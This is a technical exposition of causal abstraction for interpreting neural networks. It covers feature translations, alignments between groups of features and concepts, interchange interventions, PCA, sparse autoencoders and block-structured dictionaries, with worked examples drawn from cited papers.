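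With base input (1, 0) and source input (1, 1), swapping the second feature gives (1, 0.87), the activation vector the network would produce for x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1. The sum is 1.5 and the network outputs 0, but the algorithm predicts 1. No other rotation makes all 16 swaps of the second variable succeed either. They all succeed with the general invertible matrix that extracts the coefficients of a and b, because its features are x₁ and x₂.

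The extra freedom of a general matrix means there are more quantities to adjust. For a layer of 768 neurons, as in BERT, an orthogonal matrix has about 295,000 adjustable quantities, and a general matrix has twice as many. A general matrix can also magnify numerical errors. If the directions of two concepts are only 5 degrees apart, the formulas that separate them multiply some neuron values, and any small errors in those values, by more than 11.

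Some of the freedom in each family does not affect the test. If a concept occupies several features, any reversible change within that group does not change the result of swapping the whole group, because undoing the change restores the source's original values. Zaghw and colleagues prove a more general result about exact matches between concepts and separate groups of features. Reversible changes within the groups, followed by a reordering of the features, preserve every such match, provided we update the record of which features belong to which concept. Any other bijection destroys at least one possible match, though it may preserve others. The individual features within a group therefore need not mean anything, even if the group represents a concept.

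If a matrix translates activations into features, setting a feature always moves the activation vector along the same direction, wherever the vector starts. This doesn't work if, for example, one concept determines the vector's distance from the origin and another determines its angle. To change the distance while keeping the angle, the vector has to move in a direction that depends on where it starts. Converting a vector to distance and angle is reversible away from the origin, but no matrix can do it. Geiger and colleagues give the nested shells in recurrent networks as a case where nonlinear translations may be necessary.

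Any invertible map would do in principle. Geiger and colleagues already allowed nonlinear maps in 2023, provided that they were invertible and differentiable, but used rotations because other maps were harder to implement efficiently. Ordinary neural networks are generally not invertible, so the map needs a special design. Sutter and colleagues use a reversible residual network, or RevNet, which splits a vector into two parts and repeatedly adds a function of one part to the other. A simple step of this kind is

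f₁ = h₁ + h₂²  
f₂ = h₂

The step f₁ = h₁ + h₂², f₂ = h₂ has the inverse h₁ = f₁ − f₂², h₂ = f₂. Squaring alone is not reversible, since 3 and −3 have the same square, but the step is reversible because it leaves h₂ unchanged, so we can compute h₂² and subtract it. The added function can therefore be any neural network. If we keep f₁ fixed and raise f₂ from 0 to 1, h₁ falls by 1. If we then raise f₂ from 1 to 2, h₁ falls by 3, so the activation vector follows a curve. Stacking more steps or using larger networks inside them makes the map more flexible.

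Sutter and colleagues compared the identity, orthogonal matrices and a ten-layer RevNet on the hierarchical equality task. They trained a network with three layers of 16 neurons and tested the algorithm that computes whether each pair is equal. The identity generally had the lowest interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Orthogonal matrices did much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, while the RevNet came close to a perfect score in all three. The third layer may encode the two equalities nonlinearly, in a way that an orthogonal matrix can't capture. But a flexible map can also reach a high score by computing something that the network itself does not compute.

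All three families, including the RevNet, scored about 50 per cent on another algorithm for the task, which copies the first object into an intermediate variable and leaves all the comparing to the last step. After further experiments, Sutter and colleagues attributed the RevNet's failure to its limited capacity, because the first object's identity did seem to be present in the activations.

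## Matching groups of features to concepts

Even a good translation gives only an unlabelled list of features. To compare a network with an algorithm, we also need to know which features carry which concept and what their values mean. An alignment provides this information. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, in *Causal Abstraction*, define it as having three parts:

- a separate, non-empty group of features for each concept
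- one further group, possibly empty, for features that belong to no concept
- for each concept, a map from the settings of its group to the values of the concept

No feature can belong to two groups. Every value of a concept must come from at least one setting of its group, and usually many settings give the same value. A map can also be undefined for some settings.

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives an example in which 99 voters, divided into three social groups of 33, vote for or against a proposal. A simpler model replaces the individual votes with the total in favor in each group. One group's votes have 2³³ possible settings, about 8.6 billion, but only 34 possible totals. Fixing all 33 votes in a group also fixes its total, so this intervention has a counterpart in the simpler model. Fixing a single vote has no counterpart because it leaves the total undetermined,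 so the theory considers only interventions on complete groups.

### Agreement under intervention

Any grouping with any maps counts as an alignment, so we need a further condition to tell good alignments from bad ones. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives a medical example of what can go wrong. Researchers once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but some experiments found that raising it increased the risk and others found the opposite. The total is the sum of two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the disease. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount, one through LDL and the other through HDL, so no model that contains only the total can predict the effects of both.

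Rubenstein and colleagues call a simpler model an exact transformation of a detailed one if such conflicts never occur. The definition uses two maps. The first, τ, turns settings of the detailed model L into settings of the simpler model H. The second, ω, turns interventions on L into interventions on H. In the deterministic version that Geiger and colleagues use, every permitted intervention i must satisfy

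τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

where L_i is L after the intervention, and Solve gives the settings that satisfy all of a model's mechanisms. On the left, we intervene on the detailed model, run it and simplify the result. On the right, we find the corresponding intervention and run the simpler model. The map ω must also respect combinations. If one intervention does everything another does and fixes further variables as well, the same must hold for their counterparts, except that the two counterparts may be identical.

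Bijective translations are exact transformations that lose no information. Many other exact transformations do lose information, and Beckers and Halpern argue that the definition admits too many of them. In one of their examples, each model has two bits. In the first model X₂ copies X₁, while in the second the bits are unconnected. Suppose we may only set X₁ in the first model, and may only set both bits to the same value in the second. Every permitted intervention then leaves X₁ and X₂ equal. If we pair setting X₁ in the first model with setting both bits to that value in the second, each model is an exact transformation of the other, even though X₁ causes X₂ only in the first.

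Beckers and Halpern remove this freedom by deriving ω from τ. Their strictest definition, constructive abstraction, also requires τ to consist of separate maps from separate groups of variables. In an alignment, fixing a group to some setting must correspond to fixing its concept to the value that the map assigns to that setting. The alignment therefore determines both τ and ω. H is a constructive abstraction of L if the equation above holds for every intervention that fixes complete groups to settings for which the maps are defined. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes constructive abstraction as perhaps the paradigmatic notion of causal abstraction. Geiger and colleagues relax the definition slightly by letting a map leave some settings undefined, which Beckers and Halpern do not allow.

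Some sensible descriptions don't meet the requirement that groups be separate. Beckers and Halpern consider an object with mass m, speed v and height h, and a simpler model with two variables, kinetic energy K = ½mv² and potential energy P = 9.81mh. Both energies depend on the mass, so we can't divide the original variables into a separate group for each. We can remove this overlap with a reversible change of variables that keeps the mass and replaces speed and height with the two energies. If the mass is positive and the speed is not negative, we can recover the old variables from v = √(2K/m) and h = P/(9.81m). Each energy is now its own variable, and the mass goes into the unused group.

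A translation can't help if the concepts restrict each other. In another of their examples, a grid has 100 × 100 pixels, and the concepts are the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. If all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, the left half has at least 2,500 black pixels, because the two halves share the upper left quarter. Separate groups of features would have to allow every combination of the two counts, including 5,000 in the upper half and 0 in the left half, which is impossible.

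### Dropping variables, merging variables and merging values

Geiger and colleagues prove that any alignment is equivalent to three steps:

1. **Drop variables.** We remove the variables in the unused group and connect those upstream of them directly to those downstream. Their contribution to the computation remains, but as part of other mechanisms.
2. **Merge variables.** Each remaining group becomes a single variable whose value is the complete list of the group's values. This step loses no information.
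3. **Merge values.** Lists that count as the same concept value become one value.

For the third step, Geiger and colleagues cite an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Naming crimson as the cause would be misleading, because the bird would also have pecked at scarlet. A variable with the values "red" and "not red" describes the cause better than one with a separate value for every shade.

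They illustrate all three steps with a network for the hierarchical equality task. They chose its weights by hand so that it would carry out the algorithm in which Y1 and Y2 record whether each pair of shapes is equal and Z compares them. The network has eight input neurons, two hidden layers of eight neurons each, and two output neurons, one for True and one for False. Two input neurons represent each shape:

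- a pentagon is (0.012, −0.301)
- a square is (−0.812, 0.456)
- a triangle is (0.682, 0.333)

The first hidden layer compares the shapes within each pair. If (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂) are the codes of the shapes in the first pair, four neurons compute the positive parts of a₁ − b₁, b₁ − a₁, a₂ − b₂ and b₂ − a₂. The other four neurons do the same for the second pair. A triangle and a square, for example, produce 1.49 in one neuron, 0.12 in another and 0 in the remaining two. Two identical shapes produce 0 in all four.

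This network's neurons are already suitable features, so it needs no translation. The alignment assigns the first four neurons of this layer to Y1 and the other four to Y2. It assigns two input neurons to each shape and both output neurons to Z, and leaves the second hidden layer unused. The three steps then turn the network into the algorithm.

| Stage | Number of variables | Their values |
|---|---|---|
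| Original network | 26 | Single numbers |
| After dropping the second hidden layer | 18 | Single numbers |
| After merging variables | 7 | Lists of two or four numbers |
| After merging values | 7 | Shapes, or True and False |

For Z, the last step keeps only whether the neuron for True has a higher value than the neuron for False. For Y1, the shape codes of the nine possible first pairs produce seven different settings of the four neurons, because all three equal pairs give zeros and each of the six unequal pairs gives its own pattern. The map sends the zeros to True and the six other patterns to False. It is undefined for all other settings, since no input produces them.

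These undefined settings limit which interventions we can interpret. If we set the four neurons to arbitrary numbers, the alignment assigns no value to Y1, and the algorithm makes no prediction. But a swap always inserts a setting that some input produces, so it has a counterpart in the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues show one swap in detail. The base is (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square), the source is (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle), and Y1 takes its value from the source. In the network, this replaces four zeros with a pattern that contains 0.82 and 0.76. Both pairs now count as unequal, so the algorithm predicts True, and the network also outputs True.

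A constructive abstraction requires this agreement for all 81 inputs and for every swap from one or two sources. Geiger and colleagues report that the code accompanying the paper confirms that the agreement holds in all these cases. The later layers therefore respond in the same way to all six patterns for an unequal pair, even though the patterns contain different numbers.

### How a match can fail

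Merging values fails if the rest of the network still depends on the difference between them. Geiger and colleagues give a minimal example in a preprint of the same paper. X is 0 or 1, and Y is X + 2. Suppose we keep Y as it is but merge both values of X into one value, True. Setting X to 0 makes Y 2, and setting X to 1 makes Y 3. Both interventions now count as "set X to True", so in the simpler model Y would have to be both 2 and 3 after the same intervention.

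The preprint also gives a general recipe for building a simpler model from an alignment. Here, it produces a model in which Y doesn't depend on X and can be either 2 or 3. In the original model, where X is 0 unless someone intervenes, the only solution has Y equal to 2. The recipe therefore doesn't always give a constructive abstraction, whereas a bijective translation is always exact.

The published version of the paper leaves this example out, but both versions include a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. Its hidden neurons are

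y₁ = the positive part of x₁ − x₂  
y₂ = the positive part of x₂ − x₁  
y₃ = x₁ + x₂

and its output is half their sum. For the input (5, 4), this is (1 + 0 + 9)/2 = 5. Geiger and colleagues drop y₃, merge y₁ and y₂ into one variable, and merge its values into two, according to which number is larger. In the resulting algorithm, this variable selects either x₁ or x₂ as the output. They present the algorithm as a constructive abstraction of the network.

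The two models agree for every input but disagree under swaps. Suppose the base is (5, 4), the source is (9, 6), and we take the merged variable from the source. The first number is larger in both inputs, so the swap changes nothing in the algorithm, which outputs 5. In the network, y₁ changes from 1 to 3, so the output becomes (3 + 0 + 9)/2 = 6. The outputs differ because the network uses the size of the difference between the two numbers, while the merged variable records only its sign. The example satisfies the definition only if we restrict the interventions to the inputs, and then it shows only that the two models compute the same function.

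Building the maps can also fail. Geiger and colleagues point out that we need to choose only the groups and the maps for the inputs. We get the remaining maps by running both models on every input and pairing each group's setting with the concept's value for that input. This procedure fails if two inputs produce the same setting for a group but different values for its concept.

For example, suppose we had assigned Y1 only the neuron in the hierarchical equality network that computes the positive part of a₁ − b₁. Two pentagons give 0, because their codes are equal. A pentagon followed by a triangle also gives 0, because 0.012 − 0.682 is negative. The map would have to send 0 to both True and False, which no map can do. Swaps would also fail, because both sources insert the same number into the network, while the algorithm can predict different outputs for them. We would have to enlarge the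 group, choose different features or give up the hypothesis that the network computes Y1 at this point.

### Approximate abstraction

A constructive abstraction either holds or fails, and a single wrong swap out of half a million is enough to make it fail. Trained networks rarely meet such a standard, so researchers measure how close they come. Geiger and colleagues define an approximate abstraction by making three choices:

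- a measure of how similar two settings of the high-level model are
- a probability distribution over interventions
- a statistic, such as the average, that summarises the results

For each intervention, we compute both sides of the earlier equation and measure how similar they are, instead of requiring them to be equal. The statistic combines these measurements into a single score.

For example, a model that adds two whole numbers can be simplified by rounding every number down to a multiple of ten. For 12 + 25, the simpler model adds 10 and 20 and gets 30, which matches the true sum of 37 rounded down. For 17 + 25, it again gives 30, but the true sum is 42, which rounds down to 40. The simpler model is wrong by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more. This happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, so the average error is 4.5.

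*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) uses the largest error over all interventions instead of the average. By that standard, the error in the addition example is 10. An average can be low even if a few interventions produce large errors, and it changes if we test some interventions more often than others. The maximum avoids both problems, but one rare failure can determine the whole score.

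Interchange intervention accuracy is a special case of approximate abstraction in which the similarity is 1 if the two models' outputs agree and 0 otherwise, and the statistic is the average. To apply it to features, we first translate the network's activations into features and then align the features with the concepts. The accuracy compares only outputs, whereas a constructive abstraction requires the models to agree on every concept.

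### Changes of coordinates that preserve every match

Suppose we have found an exact match between groups of features and concepts, and another researcher uses a bijection to describe the same network with different features. By the theorem of Zaghw and colleagues mentioned earlier, the match is guaranteed to survive, whatever the high-level model, if and only if the bijection does nothing more than make reversible changes within the groups and then reorder the features.

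Suppose f₁ and f₂ carry one concept and f₃ and f₄ carry another. The theorem guarantees that the match survives if we replace f₁ and f₂ with f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂, multiply f₄ by 5, and list the results in any order. It doesn't guarantee this if we replace f₁ with f₁ + f₃, because that mixes the groups.

One half of the proof shows that the equation for exact transformations still holds after changes of this kind. We can read a concept from the new features by moving them back to their old positions, undoing the change within the group, and applying the old map. Fixing a complete group to a constant in the old features also fixes a complete group to a constant in the new ones, although the group's position and the constant may differ.

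The other half shows that every other bijection breaks at least one match, the one with a high-level model that discards nothing. In that model, the value of each concept is the complete setting of its group. If a bijection preserves this match, we can compute each old group from a single new group. Two settings of a new group can't give the same old setting, because the bijection would then send one old state to two new ones. Each old group therefore corresponds to one new group through a reversible map, and the bijection consists of changes within the groups followed by a reordering.

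The XOR example from the discussion of translations is a case of such mixing. In that example, Y₁ is 1 if the bits X₁ and X₂ differ, and Y₂ equals X₂. The table shows the edit "set X₁ to 0" in both sets of coordinates.

| X₁, X₂ before | Y₁, Y₂ before | X₁, X₂ after | Y₁, Y₂ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

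After the edit, Y₁ is 0 in two rows and 1 in the other two, so no hard intervention on Y₁ has the same effect.

Mixing doesn't always do damage, because a particular high-level model may ignore whatever the mixing changes. Zaghw and colleagues give an example with four bits in two groups, X₁ and X₂ in one and X₃ and X₄ in the other. The first concept is 1 if X₁ and X₂ differ, and the second is 1 if X₃ and X₄ differ. The new coordinates are

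Y₁ = X₁ ⊕ X₃  
Y₂ = X₂ ⊕ X₃  
Y₃ = X₃  
Y₄ = X₄

where ⊕ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are equal. If X₃ is 0, the first two bits stay the same. If X₃ is 1, both of them flip. In either case, Y₁ and Y₂ differ exactly when X₁ and X₂ differ, so we can still read the first concept from the first group.

Zaghw and colleagues count this abstraction as preserved, but interventions become more complicated. The edit "set X₁ and X₂ to 0" becomes "copy Y₃ into Y₁ and Y₂", which is not a hard intervention. The first concept still gets the intended value of 0 because the two copies are equal. A high-level model that depended on the individual values of X₁ and X₂ would not be preserved.

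The theorem is useful because some learning methods can recover groups of features but not the individual features within them. Zaghw and colleagues mention two such methods from research on identifiability, which studies how far the data determine a representation. Independent subspace analysis looks for groups that are statistically independent of each other. Additive decoders rebuild each observation as a sum of parts, one from each group. Under their assumptions, both methods are guaranteed to recover the correct groups, up to their order and reversible changes within them. The theorem implies that this ambiguity does no harm, provided that we intervene on complete groups and update the alignment.

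### Transferring an edit between learned representations

Zaghw and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a small experiment on synthetic data. Each observation is a list of ten numbers that depends on four random factors between −1 and 1. The factors form two pairs, (s₁, u₁) and (s₂, u₂). The generator computes s, u, s², su and u² for each pair and then mixes the ten results with a fixed orthogonal matrix. The concepts are s₁ and s₂, and the high-level model does not use u₁ and u₂.

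Zaghw and colleagues trained eleven autoencoders, networks that compress an observation into a short code and then rebuild it from that code. One served as the reference, and the other ten were possible recipients of its edits. Each code had four features in two groups of two, and the decoder rebuilt the observation by adding together one part from each group. They measured error as the squared error divided by the variance of the data, so always guessing the average observation would score 1.

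Only autoencoders with a reconstruction error of at most 0.01 stayed in the experiment. The reference autoencoder and four of the ten others passed, with errors between 0.007 and 0.008. The remaining six had errors of about 0.10.

Zaghw and colleagues then used examples with known values of s₁ and s₂ to identify which group of the reference carried which concept. A weighted sum of each group's two features, plus a constant, predicted that group's concept almost perfectly. They connected the reference with each recipient by encoding the same observations with both and fitting a map between the matching groups, which required no concept labels.

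An edit such as "set s₁ to 0.5" does not determine how to change the features, because many settings of the group correspond to s₁ = 0.5. A swap avoids this problem because the source input supplies the setting. For edits, Zaghw and colleagues chose the setting closest to the current one, converted it into the recipient's features, replaced the recipient's group and decoded the result. The correct answer was the observation the generator would have produced with the new value of s₁ and the other three factors unchanged.

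They tested 5,000 edits for each concept. The error was about 0.007 in the reference and between 0.009 and 0.012 in the four recipients. Leaving the observation unchanged would give an error of about 0.56, calculated from the generator's formulas. The transferred edits therefore made nearly all of the intended change, and much of the remaining error was already present when the autoencoders rebuilt unedited observations.

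However, the conditions were favourable. The decoder had the same additive form as the generator, both concepts had labelled examples, and Zaghw and colleagues excluded the six autoencoders that reconstructed the data poorly. They describe the experiment as an approximate illustration and do not claim that the learned codes form an exact constructive abstraction.

The theorem covers only deterministic models and hard interventions on complete groups. It assumes that the groups, the high-level model and an exact match between them are given. Zaghw and colleagues leave open how to find these, how to handle approximate matches, and how to test the approach on the activations of real networks.

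## Features learned without a causal model

An alignment needs a list of features, and several widely used methods produce this list without any hypothesis about the network's algorithm. A researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activation vectors of one layer, and looks for coordinates that describe those vectors simply. Researchers use the high-level model only afterwards, to work out which features carry which concept.

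### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis, or PCA, looks for the directions in which data vary most. The first component is the direction along which the activation vectors have the greatest variance. The second has the greatest variance among the directions perpendicular to the first, and so on until there are n components. If these unit-length directions are the rows of a matrix P, the translation and its inverse are

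f = P·h  
h = Pᵀ·f

PCA's matrix P is orthogonal, so the translation is exact and bijective. People often keep only the first few components to compress the data, which makes the map non-invertible. Geiger and colleagues list studies that used PCA to find subspaces related to gender, sentiment and truthfulness.

However, the directions of greatest variance don't necessarily match concepts. In the AND network that rotates its two inputs by 20 degrees, PCA would have to undo the rotation to recover x₁ and x₂. If all four input combinations are equally common, x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 0.25. The hidden layer then varies equally in every direction, so PCA can't identify the right rotation.

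Now suppose the two statements have the same truth value in three quarters of the inputs. The variance is 0.375 along the direction for their sum and 0.125 along the direction for their difference, so PCA returns the earlier features g₁ and g₂, the scaled difference and sum of x₁ and x₂.

Copying g₂ from the source (1, 1) to the base (0, 0) makes the network output 1, but an algorithm that takes only the second statement from the source predicts 0. The network is the same as before, and only the frequency of its inputs has changed.

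PCA also returns exactly n features, so it can't separate more than n concepts.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder gives up the limit of n features. It is a small network with two parts, an encoder that turns an activation vector into features and a decoder that tries to turn the features back into the activation vector:

f = σ(W_enc·h + b_enc)  
ĥ = W_dec·f + b_dec

Here f is a list of m features, usually with m much larger than n, and ĥ is the reconstruction. The function σ, which is ReLU in the simplest version, sets many features to zero and keeps the rest positive. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and the set of these directions is called the dictionary. The reconstruction is therefore a weighted sum of the directions of the active features plus a constant.

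Training adjusts both parts to minimise a loss with two terms, summed over many activation vectors:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |f_m|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which favours codes with few active features, and λ sets the balance between the two. The decoder's directions must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction error by making every feature smaller and every direction longer.

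*Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder as a set of linear probes trained without labels. The encoder detects whether a feature is present, and the decoder determines how adding it would change the activations. Researchers hope that if each input contains only a few of the network's concepts, the sparsest accurate code will have one feature for each concept.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight sparse autoencoders, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, on one layer of the language model GPT-2 Small, which has 768 neurons at that point. In the smallest autoencoder, about 35 features were active on average.

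Penalising the sum of absolute values also makes feature values too small. Suppose an activation vector consists of a single direction with strength 1, and the dictionary contains that direction. If the feature takes the value f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, the feature takes the value 0.9 instead of 1. Some newer versions avoid this shrinkage. TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k largest features for each input. JumpReLU autoencoders set a feature to zero if it falls below a learned threshold, and penalise the number of active features instead of their values.

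### Why the code is not a translation

Geiger and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder with no reconstruction error could serve as a translation, with the decoder as the inverse of the encoder. In practice there is always some error, so the result is only an approximate transformation of the network. When Leask and colleagues ran GPT-2 on their 768-feature autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the real activations, this recovered 91.5 per cent of the performance that the model loses when the layer is set to zero. Doubling the number of features raised this to 94.2 per cent.

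Perfect reconstruction would not be enough either. It means that decoding undoes encoding, but a bijection also requires encoding to undo decoding, which fails for most codes when there are more features than neurons.

The three directions in a plane from earlier, where a + c = b, are an example. Suppose that the three concepts never occur together, and that the autoencoder uses one feature to reconstruct each activation vector exactly. The vector a then has the code (1, 0, 0), and b has the code (0, 1, 0). If we start from a and set the third feature to 1, the edited code is (1, 0, 1). This decodes to a + c, which equals b, so encoding the result gives (0, 1, 0). The first and third features, which should be 1, are now 0, and the second, which should be 0, is now 1.

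Such edits also break the commutativity law if we re-encode the activations before each one. Setting the third feature to 1 and then the first to 0 gives the vector b, but making the same edits in the opposite order gives c.

The problem gets worse as the dictionary grows. Activation vectors in GPT-2 Small have 768 dimensions, so the codes that the encoder can produce fill at most 768 of the 49,152 dimensions in one of Leask and colleagues' larger dictionaries. A hard intervention on one feature will usually lead to a code that the encoder cannot produce, and so will a swap, which combines parts of two codes. The rest of the network receives only the decoded activation vector, so the code we intended has the same effect as any other code with the same decoding.

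### Carrying the error along

One repair deals with the reconstruction error by storing it as an extra term. We compute e = h − ĥ before the edit and add it back afterwards. If the edit changes the features from f to f′, the new activation vector is

h′ = W_dec·f′ + b_dec + e = h + W_dec·(f′ − f)

The network runs exactly as before if we change nothing, and changing one feature moves the activation vector only along that feature's direction. The measured effect of an edit therefore no longer includes damage from a poor reconstruction.

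But the error may contain part of the concept we want to change. In the shrinkage example, the feature's value is 0.9 and the remaining 0.1 is in the error. Setting the feature to 0 leaves a tenth of the concept in the activations, which could matter if a later layer's output depends only on whether the concept is present at all.

Some concepts may be missing from the features altogether. Leask and colleagues found a feature for the phrase "make sure" in their dictionary of 1,536 features that had no close counterpart in their dictionary of 768. When this feature was active, the smaller autoencoder's mean squared error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 otherwise. The larger one's was 2.52, compared with 2.23. Much of the information about the phrase therefore seems to go into the smaller autoencoder's error term. A swap that keeps the base's error would leave such a concept unchanged. Taking the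 error from the source would transfer the concept, but also everything else the features had missed.

The extra term also does not make the map a bijection, because the features and the error together are m + n numbers describing a vector of only n. In the example with three directions, the error is always zero, so adding it back changes nothing, and the code (1, 0, 1) still returns as (0, 1, 0).

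### Matching finished features to concepts

Geiger and colleagues describe two ways to find which of the finished features carry a given concept.

A simple baseline is a sparse probe. We label each input with the concept's value and train a linear classifier to predict the label from the features, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. The features with nonzero weights become the concept's group. This requires labels but no interventions. Because the probe selects features by correlation, it may choose one that the network never uses.

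A differentiable binary mask instead selects features by the effects of swapping them. Each feature gets a number pᵢ between 0 and 1, and the swap inserts a mixture of the base and source values:

new fᵢ = (1 − pᵢ)·(fᵢ from the base) + pᵢ·(fᵢ from the source)

We decode the new features, run the rest of the network, and compare its output with the high-level model's prediction for the same swap. The output changes smoothly with each pᵢ, so gradient descent can adjust the pᵢ to improve the agreement. By the end, every pᵢ should be close to 0 or 1, and the features with values near 1 form the group. Researchers first used such masks to select neurons, but they work for any features that come from a differentiable map. The high-level model affects only which features are chosen, not their directions.

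A mask therefore can't repair a bad set of features. The AND network has only two features and four possible masks, so we can swap the second statement in all 16 pairs of base and source and count the correct results.

| Features taken from the source | With x₁ and x₂ as features | With PCA's g₁ and g₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 12 | 12 |
| First only | 10 | 12 |
| Second only | 16 | 12 |
| Both | 12 | 12 |

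One mask succeeds every time with the right features, but when the features are the sum and the difference, all four masks score 75 per cent, the same score as a network that always outputs 0. Distributed alignment search and other methods that train the directions themselves on swaps can avoid this limit.

### Dictionary size and composed features

A sparse autoencoder's features would be easier to trust if different dictionaries converged on the same ones. Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its features do not divide into simpler ones. Earlier researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would have these properties. They also noticed "feature splitting", in which a broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. For example, a feature for base64 text split into separate features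 for letters, digits and encoded ASCII.

To test completeness, Leask and colleagues moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, a procedure they call stitching. If adding a feature improves the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction, the feature contributes information that was missing. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already represents that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. The angle between feature directions predicted the result fairly well. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, features tended to help if their directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary.

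By this criterion, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary were new, so the smallest dictionary was incomplete. The others largely covered the same information as existing features and could replace them. Some of these replacements were narrower versions of one old feature, but others resembled several at once, as if the larger dictionary had combined them.

The sparsity penalty can favour such combinations. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and each shape, and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with one. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and both have strength 1, the penalty is 2λ for the two-feature code but only 1.41λ for a single feature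 along their sum.

This preference makes it harder to align features with concepts. The nine combined features can't be divided into one group for colour and another for shape, because each feature represents both. Changing the colour of the blue square means turning off one feature and turning on another, and which one to turn on depends on the shape.

To see whether real dictionaries contain such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of a first. The first had 49,152 features. The meta-SAE was trained to reconstruct each feature's direction from a dictionary of 2,304 directions, and used four on average. It split the direction for "Albert Einstein" into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E.

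They tested these descriptions by giving the language model GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a feature's parts and asking it to pick the feature from five candidates, four of them random. It chose correctly for 73 per cent of 1,000 features, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. The parts also resembled the features of small dictionaries trained directly on the activations, which supports the idea that large dictionaries combine simpler features.

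This is good evidence that some features in large dictionaries are not atomic, but weaker evidence about what the atoms are. The second autoencoder explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, and beating random alternatives is an easy test. The experiments covered two language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, and did not include very large dictionaries. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical features exist, and advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

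### Features in blocks

Some of the splitting may instead occur because a concept occupies a plane or a curve, which a dictionary of single directions has to divide into pieces. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. In "shattering", each direction covers a small part of the curve, while in "dilution", changing and overlapping sets of directions cover different parts.

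Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replace single features with blocks of b features that switch on and off together. The reconstruction is a sum over the active blocks:

ĥ = z₁·D₁ + z₂·D₂ + …

Each D holds the b directions of one block, and each z is a list of b numbers, all zero if the block is inactive. The length of z measures how strongly the concept is present, and its direction shows which variety of the concept is present. For a block that represents the days of the week, z could have the same length for all seven days but point in a different direction for each.

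Fel and colleagues built three versions. The "vanilla" version computes all the blocks and keeps the k longest. The Grassmannian version also keeps the k longest blocks, but it makes the directions within each block perpendicular and uses the same directions for encoding and decoding, apart from one overall scale. The group lasso version shortens every block by a fixed amount and removes those that reach zero. All three choose blocks by length alone, so rotating the coordinates within a block doesn't change which blocks are chosen. This fits Zaghw and colleagues' theorem that reversible changes within a group preserve its match with a concept.

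They first tried the method on artificial data in which each point was the sum of a few contributions from single directions, circles, spheres and other curved shapes. For each shape, they picked the block that best indicated its presence and measured how much of the variance in the shape's contribution the block reproduced. The three versions of the method scored between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the best possible score of 0.99, while a TopK sparse autoencoder scored about 0.53. Some of this gap comes from the design of the comparison, because a single direction can account for at most half the variance of points spread evenly around a circle, and the data exactly followed the model that blocks assume.

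The correct features for real activations are unknown, and larger blocks always reconstruct the activations better. Fel and colleagues therefore compared the number of bits needed to describe an activation vector to a given accuracy. The total includes the choice of active units, their values, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. Blocks save the most bits on the choice of units. Picking 10 blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, while picking 30 separate features out of 3,000 takes about 239.

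Fel and colleagues found that in DINOv3, a vision model trained on unlabelled images, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single features at every dictionary size and level of sparsity they tried. Blocks of two to four features gave the shortest descriptions. Even when blocks could have 16 features, the average block used only about three dimensions, which suggests that many visual concepts in this model have more than one dimension, but only a few.

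InceptionV1, an older image classifier, has well-known neurons that each respond to curves at certain orientations. Sparse autoencoders had found more such detectors, each covering a narrow range of angles. A single block with 16 dimensions responded to every orientation and arranged them in a closed loop. As the curve turned through 360 degrees, 59 per cent of the block's variance followed a pattern that completed one cycle, 18 per cent followed one that completed two, and 12 per cent one that completed three. The two-cycle pattern is the same for a curve and for that curve turned upside down, which may explain why some of the neurons respond to both.

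Blocks can also represent properties that don't belong to any one object. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models while moving the sun, and looked for blocks in DINOv3 whose activity changed with the light. One block tracked the amount of sunlight on the object and another the amount of shadow, and both were active for all twelve models.

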